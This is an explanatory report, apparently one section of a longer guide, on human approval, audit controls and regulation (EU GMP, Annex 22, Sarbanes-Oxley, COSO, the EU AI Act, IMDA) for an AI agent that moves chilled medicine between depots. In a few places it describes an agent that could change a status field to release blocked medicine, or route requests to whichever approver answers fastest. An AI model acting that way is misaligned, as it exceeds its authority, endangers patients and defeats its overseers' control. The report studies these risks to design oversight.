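The guidelines also allow only authorised persons to enter or amend data. The Commission wrote this rule in 2013, and the text doesn't mention AI. An agent with its own login might break the rule, or it might count as another automatic connection between two systems, which companies already used then. Until regulators settle the question, having a person approve each order is safer, especially because it gives the company a name to put beside the entry.

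#### Stock that nobody may sell yet

A distributor has to quarantine medicines ("segregation" in the guidelines) while someone decides whether they are fit for sale. The Commission accepts electronic segregation for most products, so the boxes can stay on ordinary shelves while software marks them as blocked. But falsified, expired, recalled and rejected medicines need a physically separate area.

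Electronic segregation is convenient, but it makes the agent's access to the records more dangerous. Boxes behind a locked door stay there whatever the database contains, but if the only barrier is a status field, an agent that can edit it could make blocked medicine available for sale with one change. The guidelines require electronic systems to be as secure as physical separation, so the agent should not be able to change this status, even when South is about to run out.

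### Turning the truck round

Suppose someone enters the hospital's order an hour after the truck has left North, and the company calls the driver back. The EU guidelines allow medicines that have left the distributor's premises to return to saleable stock only if all of these conditions hold:

- the packs are unopened and undamaged, and the medicine has not expired or become subject to a recall;
- pharmacies and other customers without a wholesale licence have returned it within an acceptable time, for example 10 days;
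- the customer has shown that it stored, handled and transported the medicine correctly;
- a trained, competent and authorised person has examined it;
- the distributor has reasonable evidence that it supplied the medicine to that customer, and no reason to suspect a fake.

Chilled medicines also need documents showing that they were stored correctly the whole time they were away from the distributor. The evidence should cover delivery, examination, opening and repacking of the transport box, collection, and return to the distributor's refrigerator. If the temperature went outside the limits at any point, a risk assessment must show that the product is still sound.

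These conditions assume that a customer is returning the goods, and South isn't a customer. The guidelines don't cover a company's own truck turning back halfway. But their transport chapter says the distributor must be able to show that medicines weren't exposed to conditions that could harm them, so the company would need much the same temperature record. A careful company would apply the test for chilled returns anyway, and have the Responsible Person approve the medicine's return to saleable stock.

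The transfer is therefore easier to undo if the company can prove that the medicine stayed cold. If the medicine spent the whole trip in a refrigerated truck with a calibrated temperature recorder, and nobody opened the boxes, it could probably go back on sale. If it travelled in insulated boxes with cool-packs and no recorder, the company might have no such proof. It then couldn't sell the 300 units, so turning back would cost $1,500 for the return trip and about $12,000 in lost sales.

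The US rule 21 CFR 211.204 also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If storage or shipping conditions cast doubt on a returned drug, the manufacturer must destroy it unless an examination, test or other investigation proves that it meets the standards.

A temperature recorder costs little compared with $12,000, so the approval request should state whether the truck has one and name the person who would decide about a return. Under the guidelines, the Responsible Person should be contactable at all times, which helps if the truck turns back on a Saturday, when the planner may be unavailable.

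### Europe's draft rules for AI in manufacturing

The distribution guidelines predate language models, but the EU's manufacturing rules may soon cover these models directly, in a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international body through which medicines inspectors cooperate, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025.

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* treats a use of AI as critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For critical uses, it allows only models that stop learning once in operation and always give the same output for the same input, and it states that manufacturers should not use language models. It allows language models for other uses, provided that qualified and trained people (a "human in the loop") take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

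Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision should describe the operator's responsibility in writing and monitor her training and the consistency of her work, as with any other manual process. It should also keep records of the review. The operator may have to check every output, depending on the risk and on how well the manufacturer tested the model. The planted test cases described earlier would be one way to monitor her.

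Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case that shows why checking outputs one by one may still not be enough. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, advised a drug company whose AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that one site's problems had always been rated medium or low.

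The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The tool relied on words such as "sterile" and gave lower ratings when they were missing, even to some problems that deserved a high one. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. A transfer agent could fail in a similar way if the company tested it at North and then used it at a depot that serves mostly hospitals. A manager would be unlikely to spot this from a single request.

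#### Objections and current status

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency, or EMA (2026). Many opposed the blanket exclusion of language models. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports wide support for judging each use by its risk and purpose instead of prohibiting a technology. ISPE, an association for pharmaceutical engineers, argued that limiting critical uses to fixed models would restrict innovation. ISPE would let manufacturers use language models for critical purposes after rigorously evaluating them and justifying the use based on risk.

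There is a good argument for the exclusion, though. A manufacturer can test a fixed model on a set of cases and know that it will repeat those answers. A language model may give a different answer to a case it has already passed, so the same test proves less. Adding a human reviewer is a compromise that works only if the reviewer catches plausible mistakes, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw. ISPE's approach would be more convincing with measurements of how often reviewers catch mistakes, alongside test results for the model.

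EMA responded to the objections by seeking more evidence. It organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on how the annex could accommodate language models, as described in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. The agency asked experts how reliably technical safeguards can prevent invented data and wrong recommendations, and how much human oversight is still needed with those safeguards in place. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

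In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Pharmaceutical Online still described the document as a consultation draft on 4 November, and PIC/S had announced no adoption by 12 November. The final version could be much more permissive than the draft. It will also matter outside Europe, because manufacturers that export to the EU must meet EU manufacturing rules wherever they operate (PharmTech, 2026).

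Annex 22 wouldn't govern the transfer from North to South, because it covers manufacturing and not distribution. If a company applied the draft's distinction between critical and non-critical uses anyway, proposing a quantity would probably be non-critical, so a language model could do it under a qualified person's review. Deciding whether medicine from a warm truck is safe to sell would be critical, so under the draft a language model couldn't be used.

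### Who has to approve the example transfer

If the chilled medicine is an ordinary prescription drug, the manager can approve the 300 units, provided the company's procedures authorize her to. The company then has to send other decisions about the same goods to other people.

| Decision | Who has to make it | Evidence needed | Is a planner's click enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send 300 units from North to South | A trained person whom the company has authorised | Stock, simulation results, batch and expiry dates, and a truck that keeps the medicine cold | Usually |
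| Change the procedure for packing the medicine | The quality unit at a US manufacturer; the Responsible Person at an EU distributor | Proof that the new packing keeps the medicine within its temperature limits | No |
| Return the medicine to saleable stock in the EU | The Responsible Person, after an authorised person has examined it | Intact packs and a temperature record for the whole trip | No |
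| Send morphine to South in the US | The holder of a DEA certificate for ordering on South's behalf, as well as whoever releases North's stock | A complete order with a valid digital signature | No |

The approval software has to enforce these differences. The company should attach the required role to each kind of action, and the software should check that role before it accepts a decision. A common design gives each user a general right to approve or reject, which would let the planner release a returned shipment as easily as she sends one. In the EU, the Responsible Person could delegate the examination of returned goods to a trained pharmacist at North, but the company would have to record the delegation so that an inspector could see why the pharmacist's decision counted.

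A person with the right qualification could still approve the transfer that costs the company $50,000. A pharmacist who checked the batch numbers, the expiry dates and the truck's temperature recorder would find nothing wrong with the 300 units. These rules mainly protect patients from spoiled, fake or diverted medicine. The guidelines do tell distributors to meet any public service obligation under national law, which might include keeping hospitals supplied, but a distributor can't plan for an order nobody has recorded. The manager who knows about the hospital may have no pharmacy degree, but the company needs her answer as well as the pharmacist's.

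## Financial controls, AI law and liability

Inventory is an asset in a company's accounts, so transfers of it also concern accountants and auditors. US law requires listed companies to control how they authorise and record these transfers. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but probably not of one that plans inventory transfers.

### Why a transfer matters to the accounts

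Before the medicine transfer, the company owns 1,100 units, 900 in North and 200 in South. Leaving sales aside, it still owns 1,100 while 300 of them are on the truck. But if South adds the 300 units to its records before North subtracts them, the company appears to own 1,400. If North subtracts them and nobody records goods in transit, it appears to own 800.

At the end of a financial year, such an error also changes the reported profit. Accountants can calculate the cost of goods sold as opening stock plus purchases minus closing stock. If closing stock is too high, the cost of goods sold is too low and profit is too high by the same amount.

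A transfer can hide a theft. Suppose someone has stolen 150 units from South, and auditors count North on Monday and South on Thursday. If a truck moves 150 units from North to South on Monday evening and nobody records the trip until Friday, the auditors count those units twice and miss the theft. Companies therefore often stop transfers during a count, and an agent that tops up depots day and night has to stop too.

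The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a US listed company to certify its financial reports. Management must also assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the external auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. An older provision of US securities law requires accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions have management's "general or specific authorization". A policy that lets the agent ship gloves would be a general authorisation, and a manager's approval of the 300 units would be a specific one.

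These laws protect the accuracy of a company's accounts and have little to do with whether its decisions were sensible. If the company pays the hospital's $50,000 penalty and records it correctly, its financial reporting has worked. A single $50,000 error would also be too small to mislead investors in most listed companies. An agent that wrongly records goods in transit is a bigger concern because it may repeat the error on every transfer.

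### Separating the agent's settings from its approvals

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both cause and conceal an error or theft. Traditionally, different people authorise a movement of stock, handle the goods and keep the records. Using an AI agent adds the job of writing its instructions and setting its limits.

The main guidance on this comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five US accounting and auditing associations. Most US listed companies use its 2013 framework for their Sarbanes-Oxley assessments. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to generative AI, including agents. KPMG (2026) notes that COSO's frameworks set authoritative expectations, while such guidance only helps companies apply them. A company that ignored the new document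 wouldn't automatically have a deficient control, but its auditor will probably have read it.

COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its outputs. If the manager of the medicine depots could do both, she could raise the agent's limit from 50 units to 300, let it ship the medicine without requesting approval, and then restore the old limit. The approval record would show the change if it stored each version of the policy, but someone else would have to read it.

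Honest managers need the separation too, because a manager who had written a mistaken belief into the agent's instructions would be unlikely to question it when it appeared in the agent's proposal.

| Job | Who could do it | What could go wrong if the approving manager also did it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's instructions and limits | A systems team, with a second person approving changes | She could remove the need for her own approval. |
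| Load the truck | North's warehouse staff | She could send more than the order states. |
| Confirm the delivery | South's warehouse staff | She could record goods that never arrived. |
| Count the stock | Finance staff | She could hide a shortage. |

Companies already check whether any employee's login combines rights that should be separate, such as creating a transfer and confirming its receipt. They should check the agent's login the same way. Using a second agent to approve the first one's proposals does little to separate duties if the same person writes the instructions for both.

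IMDA describes how PwC, a professional services firm, divided these jobs for a report-drafting agent in Singapore. A business owner is accountable for how staff use the agent, and a risk team advises on controls. A technical team writes the prompts, chooses the model and manages updates. Subject specialists review and approve each draft. A company would have at least as much reason to divide the work for transfers, because a bad shipment is harder to correct than a bad draft.

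Changes to the agent's settings need their own approval. COSO recommends that companies treat prompts and thresholds like other controlled settings, with a version history and a way to restore the previous version. In its example, an agent matches accounting entries and posts them automatically only when its confidence is above a tested threshold. Several people must approve any change to that threshold, and the company then checks a sample of the results.

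Authorisation limits apply to people as well as to agents. If the company lets a depot manager approve transfers of up to 200 units, her approval of a transfer of 300 isn't valid, and neither are two approvals of 150 that she gives to avoid the limit. The software should check her limit as well as her identity, because an agent could otherwise send large requests to whoever answers fastest.

A small company may have only one person who understands the agent. The head of finance could review changed settings every month, but that would detect misuse only after the goods had left. A better control for irreversible transfers would be software that requires a second person's approval before a higher limit takes effect.

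According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, how much separation a use of AI needs depends on its risk and on how strongly its output influences decisions. Deloitte also recommends keeping a list of AI uses and linking each to the business processes and key controls it affects, including controls over the data it receives. For the example company, the list would show that the agent's transfers feed into the year-end stock figure.

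### What an auditor tests

An auditor first asks whether the control would work if everyone followed it. To find out, she might trace one transfer from the agent's proposal to South's delivery receipt. If the agent's login lets it create transfers without approval, the control is badly designed, however carefully the manager reads requests. Under US auditing standards, the auditor also considers whether the person who performs the control has the authority and competence to do it effectively.

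The auditor then checks whether the control worked as designed. The Sarbanes-Oxley assessment covers only the last day of the financial year, but an auditor who wants to rely on a control when checking the year's accounts needs evidence that it worked throughout the year. She should sample the trucks that left North and look for each one's approval, because a list of approvals would not include a truck that left without one.

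Samples can also miss many skipped approvals. If 9% of transfers had skipped approval, a sample of 25 would include none of them about one time in ten. Software can compare every transfer with the approval records, which is a good reason to keep both in machine-readable form.

Ordinary software is easier to test than a person or an AI agent. The commit adapter, the program that releases an order only after checking its approval, should behave identically every time, so an auditor can test each of its rules once and then check that nobody changed the program without permission. Testing a manager once is not enough, because a manager who reads requests carefully at first may later approve them with little review.

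An agent can also change during the year. COSO warns that models and their settings may change quickly, sometimes without visible notice, and that vendors' updates can alter the risks. If the AI vendor replaces the model in June, tests from March are weak evidence about July. The manager may also miss the new model's mistakes, because she will have learned to look for the old one's.

#### Whether the reviewer had grounds to decide

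An auditor would want to know what the manager saw, which results she was supposed to question, and what she did about them. A rejected transfer with a note about the hospital's order would be good evidence of a real review. Two hundred approvals at four seconds each would suggest that she was approving transfers without properly reviewing them.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few interventions and fast responses may be signs of rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from their colleagues'. These measures are easy to collect, but unusual figures are only a reason to investigate further, for example with planted test cases.

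The auditor needs more evidence when a control depends on AI. In COSO's working definition, management relies on AI when it uses an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control is well designed or works. For example, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves them after seeing only the AI's result. The company should then keep the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. COSO says the company may need less evidence if a person repeats the matching for some or all of the entries.

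At year end, the example company might ask its agent to list all the medicine on trucks. A finance manager who signed off the list without checking it would be relying on AI. If she checked a sample of the trucks against dispatch and delivery papers, she would have evidence that didn't come from the agent.

COSO expects the idea of a control failure to change, because generative AI doesn't always give the same answer and companies will increasingly set tolerances for it. A tolerance is reasonable for the agent's proposals, since some will always be bad, but it would be a poor standard for the adapter, where a single shipment without a required approval means the control has failed.

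### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some AI used in hiring, policing and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. They can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation using it) to carry out.

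The people overseeing the system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. If the article applied to the transfer agent, they might look like this:

| The overseer must be able to | For the medicine transfer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that the agent sees only recorded orders. |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Her training includes bad proposals that looked sensible. |
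| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that the $9,000 gain is an average, not a promise. |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject the 300 units or change them to 50. |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop leaves the medicine in a cold store and cancels any repeat of the order. |

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because stopping the agent's program doesn't stop a truck, and a stop halfway through packing could leave medicine on a warm loading dock. The company would have to decide in advance what should happen in the warehouse when someone presses the stop button.

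Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. A human on the loop could satisfy it if she can monitor the system and intervene in time. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses by police and border authorities are exempt from this two-person rule.

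The duty concerning automation bias is also modest. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors they catch. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and a warning about automation bias might not have changed that. A company that wants more than formal compliance has to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

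### Whether the Act covers a transfer agent

These rules probably don't apply to a company that moves medicine between its own depots. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but it doesn't list ordinary stock planning or the supply of medicines.

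The list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a listed use doesn't stop being high-risk just because a human approval step is added. Human involvement can affect this classification only indirectly, for example by helping to show that the AI performs a narrow or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

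#### Critical infrastructure

The list includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A water company's agent might move treatment chemicals between depots, and a shortage could in principle make drinking water unsafe.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes such an agent less likely to count as a safety component. A safety component must now either be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or be one whose failure endangers them. According to the regulation's preamble, systems used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation don't fulfil a safety function.

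The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support the same conclusion. An AI pressure sensor in a water network counts as a safety component, but a system that forecasts electricity demand does not, because other systems handle the core safety functions. Even a forecasting tool whose errors could affect grid stability is outside the list, because its link to any harm is indirect.

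An agent that tops up a water company's chemical stores is probably more like the forecasting tools than the sensor. This is less certain if a treatment plant has no reserve and no other alarm, because the agent's failure might then endanger people directly. A company in that position should get legal advice and build up a reserve of chemicals.

#### Managing workers

Employment may be the more common exception. The Act's high-risk list covers some AI systems that allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A transfer agent that chose drivers by how fast they had worked before could therefore be high-risk, although deciding how many units to send would not make it so on its own.

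The same problem could affect checks on the manager. If a company in the EU used an AI system to score managers on their approvals, that system might fall under the high-risk rules for employment. Simply counting how often she rejects a transfer wouldn't need AI.

#### The dates

The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, don't apply yet. The amended Act sets these dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Date |
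|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Most systems on the market before these dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Companies update AI agents often, so they will need to decide which updates count as significant. Parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

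If the example company operates in the EU, it must, like other organisations that use AI, take measures to support its staff's understanding of the technology. The amended Act doesn't require it to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Teaching the manager what information the agent lacks would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### What Singapore's framework recommends

Singapore's framework for AI agents, published by IMDA, deals more directly with approval gates, but it is guidance rather than law. It lists actions that may need human approval, including those that could make the company legally liable. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. None involves physical goods, so a supply-chain company has to add its own, such as taking chilled medicine out of storage.

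An approval request should be short and state the risk clearly, without long logs or raw data. For complex decisions, IMDA suggests letting the approver edit the agent's plan. For high-risk ones, the company can require her to write a reason before she approves or rejects. Writing a reason takes longer than clicking a button, and an auditor would find "North has confirmed that it has promised no stock" much more useful than "OK".

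Approvals can also last for different lengths of time. IMDA describes a coding agent at the Chinese technology company Tencent that can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. The software still requires new approval for a command that resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. A company could approve glove shipments for a month at a time.

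IMDA also recommends refusing an action when the approval system fails, for example because nobody can reach the supervisor. That is a good default for deleting data, which the agent can usually do later, but refusing the medicine transfer would make South lose sales it couldn't recover.

### Who pays when an approved transfer goes wrong

The company usually pays first, because it promised the hospital 250 units and using an AI agent doesn't release it from that contract. It may then try to recover the money from someone else.

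| What went wrong | Who bears the loss first | Whether the company can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the hospital's order, and the manager approved the transfer | The company | Probably not from the supplier, because the software worked correctly |
| A software fault sent 600 units instead of 300 | The company | Perhaps from the supplier, up to the limit in the contract |
| The haulier let the medicine get warm | The company | Perhaps from the haulier, whose liability is often limited too |
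| The manager deliberately sent stock to a thief | The company | From the manager or an insurer, if either can pay |

Contracts with AI suppliers typically limit liability to the fees paid, often a year's subscription, according to Foley & Lardner. Many also exclude consequential losses, which can include lost production and excess stock. If the agent cost $20,000 a year and a software fault led to the $50,000 penalty, the company could recover at most $20,000 under such a limit. It might recover nothing if the contract treated the penalty as a consequential loss.

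Proving the supplier's fault may also be difficult. Foley & Lardner gives the example of an agent that reroutes a temperature-sensitive shipment through extreme temperatures to avoid a bottleneck. The cause could be the model, the weather data, the company's settings or the lack of human oversight, and a different party may be responsible for each. The firm recommends contracts that give the customer access to decision logs and require the supplier to help with audits.

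An approval gate can weaken a company's claim against its software supplier. Foley & Lardner argues that suppliers should accept more liability when their systems act without human approval. A supplier could use the same reasoning to argue that it is less liable when a manager saw the proposal and accepted it. The company should therefore negotiate in advance who pays when a person approves an action because the software showed her wrong information.

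A depot manager who approves a bad transfer is unlikely to owe the hospital anything personally, and is more likely to lose a bonus or her job. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes their employees make at work, and many countries restrict what an employer can recover from an employee for an honest mistake. Employees can still be held personally responsible for fraud and for some duties that the law places on a named person. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

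### When approval only shifts the blame

An approver has reason to worry about an approval step that makes her responsible without letting her judge the requests. For example, a company might send her 60 requests an hour, show her one line about each, and complain whenever she delays a truck. If a transfer fails, the record contains her name and the time of her click. Both the agent's supplier and the executives who bought the agent and set the pace can point to her approval. Requiring her signature also costs the company less than giving her better data, so the company may choose the signature even if it prevents few mistakes.

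The usual reply is that whoever signs off on a decision must also have authority, time and information. COSO similarly says that the owners of AI systems need the authority to make changes as well as accountability for the results, and warns that "Assigning ownership without capability invites failure." The same reasoning applies to anyone who has to approve what the system proposes.

The manager has real authority only if she can reject a transfer without harming her pay or her standing at the company. If her bonus depends on South's sales while a different department pays contract penalties, she loses money only when she rejects a transfer. The company would also have to judge a refusal by what she knew at the time, even if the transfer would have turned out well.

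It is easier to check whether the approver has enough time. At 60 requests an hour, she has one minute for each, but the manager in the earlier queueing example needed six. The information she receives should include what the agent couldn't see.

In the hospital case, it may be fair to put some of the blame on the manager. She knew about the order, and if she was asked in the request whether North had promised any stock and had two days to answer, she had a chance to prevent the loss. But somebody else took the order and didn't record it, and the company let people accept large orders by phone without entering them. If the company only disciplined the manager, the next unrecorded order could cause the same loss.

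A company that can't give its reviewers enough authority, time and information would do better to set a hard limit on the agent's transfers, or to let the agent act alone and hold the executive who wrote its policy responsible for the results. The second option wouldn't make the transfers safer, but it would place responsibility on someone with the power to change the system.
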